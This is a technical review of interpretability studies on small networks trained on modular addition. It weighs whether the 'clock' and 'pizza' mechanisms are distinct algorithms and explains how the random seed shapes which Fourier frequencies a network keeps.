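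Because the weights in M lie between 0 and 1, those in M′ lie between 1 − α and 1. A head can therefore weight one number at most twice as heavily as the other at α = 0.5, and at most ten times as heavily at α = 0.9. So the rate limits how strongly attention can respond to the inputs, and the clock needs that response for its multiplication.

Zhong and colleagues trained three sets of transformers:

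- one-layer networks of width 128, each with a random attention rate between 0 and 1
- one-layer networks with a random width between 32 and 512 as well as a random attention rate
- networks with two, three or four layers, width 128 and a random attention rate

Width here means the length of the embedding. Each network has four times as many neurons as its width, so 512 at width 128. All the networks were trained on 80% of the addition table mod 59 for 20,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 2. Zhong and colleagues dropped the minority of runs that had not reached 100% accuracy on the other 20% by the end. They used a large training fraction and a small modulus to speed up training, so these experiments provide little evidence about delayed generalization.

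### The boundary between clock and pizza

At width 128, the circular networks change from pizzas to clocks on both scores as the attention rate rises. The attention rate at which clocks replace pizzas increases with width, and Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear in attention rate and width.

Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary by logistic regression, which finds the line that best separates two groups of points. One line separates networks with gradient symmetricity above 98% from the rest, and another separates those with distance irrelevance below 0.6. Logistic regression on two settings always produces a straight line, even if the groups overlap or the true boundary curves. The scatter of runs around the line would show how linear the boundary really is, but the paper doesn't report how many runs fall on the wrong side. The cutoff of 0.6 is also higher than the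 0.4 they otherwise use to divide typical pizzas from typical clocks.

The proposed explanation is that the algorithm depends on which part of the network does most of the computation. Attention can multiply, which the clock requires. The linear layers and their ReLUs can produce absolute values, which are enough for the pizza. At a high attention rate the network can easily use attention to multiply, but at a low rate it has to depend on the linear layers and ReLUs.

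On this account, width matters because widening the network adds a lot of capacity for the pizza and hardly any for the clock. Going from width 32 to 512 raises the number of neurons from 128 to 2,048, but the network still has four attention heads, and each still assigns a single weight to each number.

The account predicts that a wide enough network should learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tried this at width 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. "After several tries" they obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, and both values indicate a pizza. So a network with ordinary attention doesn't have to learn a clock. The result is weaker evidence for the boundary, because they don't say how many tries it took or what the other networks learned.

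The boundary seems to persist when the design changes. Zhong and colleagues found it again when they replaced ReLU with the smoother GeLU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. They did not filter the last two variants by circularity, because the score is not well defined there, so the filter alone is unlikely to explain the transition. However, their original one-layer results look noisier without the filter.

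However, part of the pattern in gradient symmetricity comes from the network's design. With uniform attention, the neurons receive the sum of the two embeddings, plus a direct copy of b's embedding that bypasses attention. The network therefore has little scope to treat a and b differently, so a score near 1 at α = 0 reflects the design more than what the network learned. Distance irrelevance is more informative near α = 0.

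### Networks in between

Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction, but they also describe it as continuous and suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, in which some circles would act as clocks and others as pizzas. One could test this by isolating each circle of an intermediate network and fitting both formulas to its logits, as they did for Model A. They do not report such a test, so these hybrids remain a conjecture.

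A mixture could also arise within a single frequency. In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some neurons that combine two signals at the same frequency. One is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which is what a pizza's neurons receive. The other depends on a + b, which requires the kind of product that the clock uses. They interpret attention here as a nonlinearity too weak to supply the product to every neuron. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report both kinds of signal in networks with uniform attention too, but there the products appear only in later layers and in the logits. They conclude that the clock and the pizza are one mechanism. If so, intermediate scores would reflect the proportions of a mixture, not a choice between two algorithms.

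The mixture may also change during training. Zhong and colleagues followed a one-layer network with an attention rate of 1 and saw an early pizza-like pattern in its logits gradually disappear. At least in that run, the network's score depends on when training stops. This is a single run, and they don't show whether networks nearer the boundary stop partway through this change.

### Does the seed alone change the algorithm?

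Zhong and colleagues write in their abstract that small changes to settings and initial weights can lead to different algorithms. Their main experiments cannot separate these two causes, because any two runs differ in both. Each run has its own randomly drawn attention rate and, in the second set of runs, its own width.

The diagram still provides some indirect evidence about the seed. If two networks with almost the same rate and width learned different algorithms, the seed would be the likelier explanation, because a tiny change in the rate should rarely matter by itself. Overlap between clocks and pizzas near the boundary would therefore be evidence that the seed has an effect, but the fitted lines don't show how much overlap there is.

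Zhong and colleagues did hold the settings fixed in additional experiments with perceptrons. They trained several designs repeatedly, with embeddings of 256 numbers and otherwise the same data and training as before, and the results differed greatly between designs. Perceptrons with two hidden layers were more pizza-like and more often circular than those with one. One-layer perceptrons that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together had very high distance irrelevance and were more likely to be non-circular.

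But runs of the same design did not always give the same result. Zhong and colleagues analyze one circular network from the side-by-side design, although that design leaned towards non-circular embeddings. The same settings can thus produce both kinds of network, and the seed must account for the difference. This claim is narrower than the one in their abstract because it concerns the shape of the embedding, not a switch between clock and pizza.

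For transformers, repeated runs at fixed settings exist only for the two extremes, fully learned attention and uniform attention. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in all five of their seeds with learned attention. With uniform attention, the 151 networks of Yip and colleagues followed the pizza pattern to varying degrees. This suggests that the seed affects how neatly a network carries out its algorithm more than which algorithm it learns, though five seeds could easily miss a rare alternative.

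In the largest set of repeats, however, transformers with ordinary attention (attention rate 1) overlapped substantially with those with uniform attention (rate 0), and neither score always separated the two groups. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design, according to their appendix, and computed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ triples, which removes the sampling noise of the original version. The ordinary-attention networks ranged widely between the perceptrons that add the embeddings and those that concatenate them.

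Within one of these groups, every run used the same settings, so the spread must come from the seed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute it to how well a network's learned frequencies work together and how differently its neurons treat a and b. Because the frequencies matter, a seed could change a network's score without changing its algorithm. When several pizzas have frequencies that cover each other's weak spots, the right answer's logit depends less on a − b, and distance irrelevance can rise even if every circle is still a pizza.

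Comparisons between the two groups are harder to interpret because the groups differed in more than attention rate. The networks with ordinary attention also had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with uniform attention.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also understate the gap they measured. They compared the groups using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. In the text they describe the groups as very close under all metrics, but in their table they label the 0.77 an "extremely strong difference". A fairer reading is that the two kinds of transformer differ clearly in how symmetrically they treat their inputs and much less in how their logits depend on a − b.

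Neither group of researchers trained many seeds at a single attention rate between 0 and 1, where the seed should be most likely to change which algorithm a network learns. The experiment would take little compute. It would involve training a few hundred seeds at one width and one rate close to the fitted boundary, then isolating each network's circles and scoring them separately.

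## Are clock and pizza two algorithms or one?

Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Zhong and colleagues find that their clock and pizza networks differ both in the operations they perform and in the formulas their logits follow. A second group, based mainly at McGill University, compares the inputs to the neurons and the network's overall strategy, and finds that these are the same in both. The McGill group has good evidence about the first layer of neurons, which suggests that the textbook clock, in which attention does the multiplying, is not the main mechanism in the networks they examined. Their broader claim, that all these networks run one abstract algorithm, is harder to assess because few successful networks could contradict it.

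### The case for two

The clock multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b, while the pizza adds them and takes absolute values. These operations keep different information. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (5, 5) and (0, 3) both have the answer 3. The clock sends both pairs to the position of 3, so its later steps receive the same signal for each. The pizza sends (5, 5) to the edge of the circle and (0, 3) to a point on the opposite side of the centre, about a fifth of the way out. Its later steps have to produce the same answer from two very different signals.

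The difference also appears in the output, where only the pizza's logits are weaker for nearly opposite pairs. Model A (uniform attention) and Model B (learned attention), the typical pizza and clock networks of Zhong and colleagues, also score very differently on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Zhong and colleagues also found that, along the first six principal components of the embedding, the gradients for a and b matched closely in Model A but generally did not in Model B.

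Circle isolation is probably the best evidence in "The Clock and the Pizza" for two algorithms, because it is an intervention. With a single circle left, Model A's errors depended on a − b and Model B's did not. Since the same intervention led to different errors, the two models seem to compute the answer differently.

However, the evidence that Model B multiplies its inputs in the attention step is indirect. Zhong and colleagues report fits of the clock and pizza formulas for Model A but not for Model B. For Model B, they rely on its asymmetric gradients, its lack of dependence on a − b, and earlier work by Nanda and colleagues on a similar transformer. Nanda and colleagues did find products of waves in a and waves in b, but in the neurons' combined output, after the ReLU. Yip and colleagues' uniform-attention network had clock-like logits, so a good fit at the output is not enough to tell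 whether attention or the ReLUs did the multiplying. That requires examining the neurons' inputs.

### The Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues for a single algorithm, starting from a theorem about remainders. If a modulus is a product of smaller numbers with no common factors, the remainders modulo those numbers determine the remainder modulo their product. Since 91 = 7 × 13, for example, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91.

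One can therefore add modulo 91 by doing two smaller sums. To add 45 and 56:

1. Modulo 7, the numbers leave 3 and 0, so the answer leaves 3. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
2. Modulo 13, they leave 6 and 4, so the answer leaves 10. It must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
3. Only 10 is on both lists, and 45 + 56 = 101 does leave 10 when divided by 91.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A network that places numbers on circles could carry out this procedure exactly. With p = 91 and k = 7, numbers 13 apart land on the same point, so the circle has only 13 positions, with seven numbers at each. A neuron that takes this circle as input responds only to the remainder modulo 13. A circle with k = 13 gives the remainder modulo 7 in the same way.

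The researchers first expected networks to do this whenever the modulus had suitable factors. But their networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the factors, along with others that did not, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. Because of this, and because a prime modulus has no suitable frequencies, they loosened the definition of a coset.

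### Approximate cosets

At frequency k = 11 with modulus p = 66, the number 6 sits exactly one full turn from 0, because 11 × 6 = 66. All multiples of 6 therefore share one position and form an exact coset. When p = 67, the number 6 sits 66/67 of a turn from 0, just short of the same position. The numbers 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12 then lie in a row, each 1/67 of a turn from the next, so a neuron that responds strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to the others.

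An approximate coset is a set of numbers that sit next to each other on the circle for a given frequency. They also appear in Zhong and colleagues' Model A. One of its circles has a frequency of 15 (equivalent to 44, since p = 59). Adding 4 to a number moves it one place around this circle, because 4 × 15 = 60 is one more than 59, so a neuron there that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

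The approximate Chinese remainder theorem combines several of these runs. If p is again 7 and the answer is 2, the numbers closest to 2 on the circle with k = 1 are 1 and 3. On the circle with k = 2, where the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, they are 5 and 6. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6} have only 2 in common. The network adds the logits from all its circles rather than literally intersecting sets, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle falls behind on another. The number of frequencies the template requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

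*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares this template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring linked items that programmers can implement with different data structures. It says that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the template needs, so the paper, taken alone, is compatible with the circuits being different. It reserves the word "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used it for what a network does at a single frequency.

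### Simple neurons

The template becomes testable through a specific model of what each neuron computes. A simple neuron has one frequency and two preferred numbers, s for the first input and t for the second. Before the ReLU, its summed input, or pre-activation, is

cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t),

and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos w(c − s − t). A neuron with s = 2 and t = 1 responds most strongly to the pair (2, 1) and most favours the answer 3. If s = t, the neuron favours the answer 2s, which is the doubling that Yip and colleagues found in their pizza networks.

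In a clock, the attention step would compute the products, so the neurons would receive a wave in a + b. That wave is a second-order term because it expands into products of a wave in a and a wave in b, while the two waves in a simple neuron are first-order. If the first layer of a clock network turns out to contain simple neurons, most of the multiplication has not yet happened when the signal reaches them.

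In Theorem 4.4, the researchers prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers activate on combinations of these cosets. The proof is short. A cosine is large near its peak, and the numbers near the peak by definition form a run along the circle. As the researchers acknowledge in an appendix, every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, so the argument depends on whether trained neurons are simple.

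They checked this in three ways:

- **Width.** They trained 500 one-layer networks of each design on addition mod 59 at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. Some neurons in the narrower networks also responded weakly to a second frequency. This became rarer as the networks widened, and single waves fitted better.
- **Depth.** They varied the learning rate and weight decay over a large grid, with ten seeds for each combination, and replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. A combination passed only if all ten networks still answered every pair correctly. Perceptrons with one to four layers mostly passed with first-order waves in every layer. Transformers passed with first-order waves in the first layer, but their later layers needed second-order terms as well.
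- **Moduli.** They trained perceptrons on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013, both prime and composite, and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The result for the first layer of transformers bears most directly on the dispute because it includes networks with learned attention. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast it with the second-order fits that Nanda and colleagues reported for all neurons. The replacement test is demanding because it requires perfect accuracy from all ten seeds. But accuracy is a forgiving measure, since a network that combines several frequencies can lose some of its margin without making a mistake.

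### Discs and tori

If the first layer consists of simple neurons, their preferred numbers s and t determine what the whole layer can represent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues work this out for a frequency cluster, the set of all neurons in a layer that respond mainly to one frequency. They write a neuron's pre-activation as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ play the role of s and t.

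Suppose that φ = ψ in every neuron. The angle-sum identity then turns the pre-activation into

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

The phase differs between neurons, but the two brackets are the same for all of them. The cluster, whether it has 20 neurons or 500, therefore receives only two numbers that depend on the inputs. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint used by the pizza algorithm. Plotted for all pairs (a, b), these sums fill a disc.

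If the phases differ, the brackets are no longer common factors, and the cluster receives four separate numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives the position of a and the other the position of b. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc, which loses information. On the disc, (2, 5) and (5, 2) land on the same point, which is harmless because their sums are equal, but pairs of nearly opposite numbers crowd together near the centre although their sums differ. On the torus, every pair has its own point, and none is near the centre.

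This is their Theorem 4.1, which requires some technical conditions on how training distributes the phases. They note that under the theorem's assumptions the disc and the torus are the only possible representations, so the clock's cannot occur. The clock is excluded because the theorem assumes simple neurons, which cannot receive a wave in a + b. Whether trained networks learn clocks is therefore an empirical question.

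### The disc inside the clock model

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed Model A and Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had released. In each model, they took one frequency cluster (frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B), computed its neurons' pre-activations for all 59² input pairs, and applied principal component analysis. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a disc. The same happened in a perceptron that adds the two embeddings. In a perceptron that concatenates them, each of the first four components explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

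This finding fits poorly with the view that Model B is a clock. The two algorithms should differ most in the first layer after attention, where an ideal clock would place the pairs on a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at one point. An ideal clock's first two principal components would also explain nearly all the variance, so the relevant evidence is the shape, not the percentage of variance explained.

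The 99% figure limits how much the phases can differ. In a simple neuron whose phases differ by an angle Δ, the share of the variance outside the disc's two directions is sin²(Δ/2). If this share averages under 1% over the cluster, a typical phase difference is at most about 11°, or roughly two steps on a circle of 59 numbers. Attention in Model B therefore seems to do little to separate the two inputs, at least in this cluster.

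The activations after the ReLU support the same conclusion. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summed them over the cluster, the total in both models was highest for pairs with a = b and fell steadily as the numbers moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm. The learned-attention network also showed faint patches of activity away from the a = b diagonal, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trace to the few neurons whose input also includes a wave in a + b.

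### Hundreds of retrained networks

One cluster from each of two models is a small sample, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also surveyed the neurons in 703 one-layer networks of each of the four designs. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron has equal phases, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b.

In both kinds of transformer, the pairs clustered near the diagonal with a modest spread. They lay almost exactly on the diagonal in the adding perceptron and were scattered widely in the concatenating one. The maximum mean discrepancy was 0.034 between the two transformers, 0.20 between the uniform-attention transformer and the concatenating perceptron, and 0.17 between the learned-attention transformer and that perceptron.

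The method reads off one pair of phases per neuron, as if every neuron were simple. A pure clock neuron would respond equally to all pairs with the same sum, and the method would record one of them more or less arbitrarily. But such neurons would be scattered far from the diagonal, so the clustering in the learned-attention networks is reasonable evidence that few of their neurons are pure clock neurons.

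The same data also show that the transformers are not plain adders. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how far each neuron's centre of activation lies from the diagonal and compared the designs on that distance. The discrepancy between either transformer and the adding perceptron was about 0.75 to 0.77, larger than the 0.64 to 0.70 between the transformers and the concatenating perceptron. But neurons in the adding perceptron have almost no spread, so even a small spread makes another design easy to distinguish from it. The discrepancy therefore measures how easily two designs can be told apart more than how much their mechanisms differ.

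### Later layers and logits

For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count the holes in a shape. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow. They estimated these numbers for every frequency cluster in 100 seeds of each design with one, two and three layers.

In the first layer, the adding perceptron and both transformers mostly had discs, and the concatenating perceptron had tori. From the second layer on, the clusters became discs or circles, and the logits were roughly circular in every design. The two transformers had nearly the same shapes, except that the one with learned attention had fewer discs in its later layers. The software also classified some logits as discs, but it had missed a small hole in every case the researchers checked by hand.

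Under the pizza formula, one frequency's logits for the pair (a, b) lie at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, so together they form a thick ring. For p = 59, the hole in an ideal pizza's ring is only 0.027 times as wide as the ring, which may explain the missed holes. An ideal clock's logits form a thin circle. A thick ring and a thin circle have the same Betti numbers, since both have one loop. But the ring is thick because the logits depend on a − b, and Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by that dependence. So we can't tell from matching Betti numbers whether the logits follow the same formula.

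The plots bear on that more directly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that the logits of both transformers form a ring of this kind and that those of the concatenating perceptron are closer to a true circle. If this is right for Model B, each of its frequencies depends on a − b. Its full logits could still be independent of a − b, as observed, because several frequencies can cover each other's weak spots. The circle isolation result is harder to explain. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, no other frequency could compensate, yet the logits of Model B still did not depend on a − b.

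A possible explanation is that isolation also changes Model B's attention. Attention reads the same embeddings as the rest of the network, so deleting most of the embedding changes the proportions in which Model B mixes its two inputs, and the remaining network may not work like the intact one. Model A's attention is uniform, so isolation cannot change it. Fitting both formulas to each frequency cluster's share of the logits in the intact Model B would avoid this problem.

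### Why the two scores still disagree

If the first layers of Models A and B match, their very different scores need an explanation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose unequal phases, which explains the scores of the two perceptrons but doesn't explain Model B's very well. If the phases in Model B are typically within about 11° of each other, the gradients for the two inputs should point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of roughly 0.98, but Model B scored 0.33. Either the cluster they plotted is unrepresentative of Model B, or something other than the phases makes its gradients asymmetric.

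Attention may explain Model B's low score. The disc describes the signals that neurons receive for the 59² real input pairs, while a gradient measures what would happen if an embedding moved slightly in any direction, including off the circle, where no number lies. In a transformer with learned attention, moving the embedding of a changes both a's own contribution and the weights that attention gives to the two numbers. Two networks can therefore send their neurons the same signals for every real input and still react differently to small changes in the embeddings. If this happens in Model B, the low score reflects a real difference in how the network works, but one that may matter little for the sums it computes.

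A set of pizzas that cover each other's weak spots can also produce high distance irrelevance, so that result is easier to reconcile with the disc. The low gradient symmetricity is harder for the one-algorithm view to explain.

In the appendix that evaluates the scores, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both transformers are "far from vector addition", although their main text finds the vector-addition disc in both. By their measure of gradient symmetricity, the uniform-attention transformers are further from the adding perceptrons (1.27) than the learned-attention transformers are (0.97). But a uniform-attention transformer sums its embeddings by design, apart from a direct copy of b's embedding. The measure again reflects how easily one can tell the groups apart, so neither a large nor a small value can show whether the algorithms are the same.

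The training setup could matter too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table in batches of 59, with a weight decay of at most 0.0001, whereas Zhong and colleagues used full batches and a weight decay of 2. The two optimizers apply weight decay differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The survey of 703 seeds is therefore weak evidence about networks trained under the strong weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used to produce grokking. Only the analysis of the released Model B covers that kind of training, and Model B is a single network.

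### Could the abstract algorithm be false of any network?

A claim that all networks share an algorithm is informative only if some possible network would not fit it. The template in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* excludes a network that memorized the table entry by entry, and one whose neurons respond to no particular frequency. It also requires networks to use only a logarithmic number of frequencies. The paper describes one-layer perceptrons without a trainable embedding that violate this requirement by learning all of the frequencies, about p/2.

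However, the template excludes very little among networks that use circles and a few frequencies. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, so a run may stretch around the entire circle. In the example with p = 67 and k = 11, a neuron whose response to one input is a plain cosine is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers. Saying that this neuron activates on an approximate coset means little more than saying that it is active on about half of a circle.

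An active neuron also does not necessarily support the right answer. A neuron with equal phases is active whenever the midpoint lies within 90° of its preferred direction. Because the answer's angle is twice the midpoint's, a midpoint 60° away puts the right answer 120° from the answer whose logit the neuron raises most, so the neuron lowers the right answer's logit. The right answer has the highest logit only after the network adds up many neurons, as in the integral of Yip and colleagues. Describing each neuron as selecting a set that contains the answer omits this cancellation between neurons, which is a large part of how the network finds the right answer.

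The template is compatible with opposite results on exact cosets. For p = 66, whose factors are 2, 3 and 11, the researchers trained 5,000 networks and found that all designs preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. They call this strong evidence that networks try to learn something like the theorem. For p = 91, they trained perceptrons with 100,000 seeds and found no preference for such frequencies, just as for the prime modulus 89. They take this as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus has factors. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but if both results support the template, then the template does not predict either of them.

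Some neurons do not fit the simple model. About a quarter of the perceptrons trained with p = 91 contained what the researchers call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several frequencies that are multiples of one another. After rescaling, some of these neurons have half-integer frequencies. The researchers count fine-tuning neurons as instances of approximate cosets too. Deleting two small groups of them from one network barely changed its accuracy.

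The more geometric version of the claim has a similar problem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs approximate one map from a point on a torus, given by the angles of a and b, to a point on a circle, given by the angle of a + b. The formulas for this map are the clock's two trigonometric identities. But any network that embeds its inputs on circles starts from a torus, and any network whose logits follow cos w(a + b − c) ends on a circle. A correct network of this type therefore approximates the map whatever it does in between. The hypothesis becomes informative only when they specify the intermediate shapes, and there they find that some networks form a disc and others a torus.

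An appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the approximate theorem as a "computational-level" solution. The term comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of description: which problem a system solves (the computational level), how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the solution. Two systems can agree at the computational level and still use different algorithms, so the appendix comes close to conceding that clock and pizza may be two algorithms.

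### Which differences survive

The disagreement narrows once "same algorithm" is defined. The table compares the two transformers with each other and the two perceptrons with each other.

| Meaning of "same algorithm" | Uniform and learned attention | Adding and concatenating perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers to every pair | Same | Same |
| Same logit formula | Different in Models A and B, but the scores overlap across seeds | Different |
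| Same first-layer geometry | Nearly the same, a disc | Different, a disc and a torus |
| Same response to small changes in the embeddings | Different on average, with overlap | Different |
| Same abstract template | Same | Same |

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock from the pizza by the logit formula, which still separates their two models. The formula is also the most useful level of description for predicting which input pairs a damaged or undertrained network will get wrong, but it is a poor guide to the mechanism.

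For transformers, the strongest support for the one-algorithm view comes from first-layer geometry. If most first-layer neurons are simple and have nearly equal phases, then networks with learned attention mostly add their embeddings, and the ReLUs do the multiplication with a small contribution from attention, so calling these networks clocks would be misleading. The geometry also shows a difference that the clock–pizza distinction misses. A perceptron that concatenates its inputs has no attention, yet its first layer represents the two inputs separately on a torus, and its logits depend less on a − b than a pizza's do.

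Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that uniform and trainable attention "implement the same algorithm". They have shown that the neurons receive nearly the same signals, and their survey suggests that this holds for most seeds under their training settings. They have not explained Model B's asymmetric gradients or its behaviour after circle isolation. All five people who wrote the earlier of the two main papers for the one-algorithm view also worked on the later one, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The neurons that Yip and colleagues found fit the simple-neuron model, but only for uniform attention, where both sides expect this.

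One could narrow the gap considerably by fixing Model B's attention weights at their average values, so that they no longer respond to the inputs, and measuring the accuracy and logits. If the model is a clock, its accuracy should collapse, because it could no longer multiply. If it is a pizza with a weak attention correction, it should keep most of its accuracy, and its logits should become only somewhat less even.

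## Why do different runs settle on different frequencies?

When the modulus is prime, every frequency is equally useful by itself, so the random choices in a run must determine which ones a network keeps. Two studies trace the outcome to the initial weights. In networks that train their embeddings, a frequency that starts out strong in the embedding is more likely to remain at the end. In simpler networks without embeddings, each neuron settles on a single frequency. Theory links which frequency it settles on to the frequency's initial size in the neuron's weights and to how well the neuron's input and output weights line up at that frequency. Neither result yet predicts which few frequencies a particular network will use.

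### Why the seed has to decide

When p = 7, we can rename each number by multiplying it by 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7. The numbers 0 to 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. All sums stay correct under the new names. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, the new name of 3. A circle with frequency 1 under the new names has frequency 3 under the old ones.

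When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and the training program draws the initial weights and training examples without regard to which symbol stands for which number. Each frequency must therefore turn up equally often over many seeds. The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained had frequencies that hardly overlapped, which is consistent with this.

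The argument applies to single frequencies but not to sets of them, because how useful a frequency is depends on which others the network already has. Suppose a network with p = 59 uses two frequencies with equal weight, so that the right answer's logit is 2. With frequencies 1 and 8, the right answer leads the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.32. With frequencies 1 and 2, it leads by only 0.03, because an answer that is off by one scores almost as high at both frequencies.

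### How many frequencies a network learns

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that perceptrons with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all the frequencies (29 for p = 59), rather than settling on a few. A one-hot input is a list of p entries with a 1 in the position of the given number and 0 everywhere else, so these networks have no embedding to train. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies, typically to between three and seven in published work.

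The large number is easier to explain than the small one, because more frequencies give a lower loss. He and colleagues showed this with networks whose weights they set by hand, using 128 neurons and p = 23. They kept the size of the weights fixed and varied only how many of the 11 frequencies the neurons covered:

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
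| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

Networks with embeddings don't spread their neurons over all the frequencies, even though the same number of neurons performs far better when spread that way. The McGill group, which found the drop, says it does not know the cause.

### How few are enough

Theorem 4.7 in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* at least explains why a handful can work. It is the source of the estimate that about ln p random frequencies are enough. With m frequencies of equal weight, the right answer's logit is m. It beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

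m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For p = 59, a margin of 10% (δ = 0.1) and a probability of 90% (ρ = 0.9), the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The ratio is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough.

The formula follows from the chance that a wrong answer scores too close to the right one. Each random frequency places a wrong answer at a random angle from the right one. To score within 10% of the right answer, it has to land at a small angle on nearly all the circles at once. The chance of that is at most about (eδ/π)^(m/2), so here each additional frequency multiplies the bound by 0.29. There are about p/2 wrong answers to rule out, since answers that are too high or too low by the same amount score the same. With four frequencies, the chance that at least one wrong answer comes too close is at most about 22%. With five, it is at most about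 6.5%, which is under the permitted 10%.

The theorem is about random sets of cosines, though, and doesn't involve training. It doesn't explain why a network would stop at five, and it treats all sets of five as interchangeable, although some have much better margins than others.

### When the modulus has factors

The renaming argument weakens if the modulus is composite, because a multiplier that shares a factor with the modulus gives several numbers the same name. With p = 66, no allowed renaming turns frequency 11, whose circle has only six positions, into frequency 1, whose circle has 66. Training can therefore favour one over the other, which is consistent with the preference for exact cosets that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports for this modulus. In transformers with learned attention, for instance, the first layer learned frequency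 6, which puts six numbers at each of 11 positions.

The paper suggests that exact cosets reduce the approximation error that builds up in deep networks. This is plausible, but networks trained with p = 91 did not show the preference. Perhaps training favours only circles with very few positions. The modulus 66 has frequencies with two, three or six positions, while 91 has none with fewer than seven. The paper does not test this explanation.

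### Competition in the embedding

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked which frequencies last in a network that trains its embedding. Their network gives each number a 128-entry embedding, concatenates the embeddings of a and b, and passes the result through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it on 80% of the table for p = 59 for 30,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.5 to make it generalize quickly.

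To follow each frequency, they used a Fourier transform, which splits the embedding into one component per frequency:

F_k = Σ_n e^(−2πi·kn/p) · E_n

Here E_n is the embedding of the number n, and the signal of frequency k is the squared length of F_k. At the start, all 29 frequencies have roughly equal signals. During training, most of the signals shrink to almost zero, while three to five frequencies settle into clear circles. Ding and colleagues describe these frequencies as surviving.

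A random embedding of this size already contains every circle, meaning that suitable weights could read out any of them. This is possible whenever the embedding has at least as many entries as there are numbers. To test this, Ding and colleagues froze the initial embedding and trained only the rest of the network. Test loss was much lower when the embedding had more than 59 entries. Training the embedding therefore keeps some of these circles and lets the others fade.

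Frequencies with the strongest initial signals tend to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other weights and the data split every time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. This share averages out much of the luck in single runs. Runs from the same embedding kept different frequencies, so the embedding influences the outcome but doesn't determine it.

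The frequencies start with similar signal strengths, which makes it less surprising that different runs settle on different ones. In a random embedding with 128 entries per number, the 29 signals vary by only about 9% around their average, and the strongest typically starts around 20% above it.

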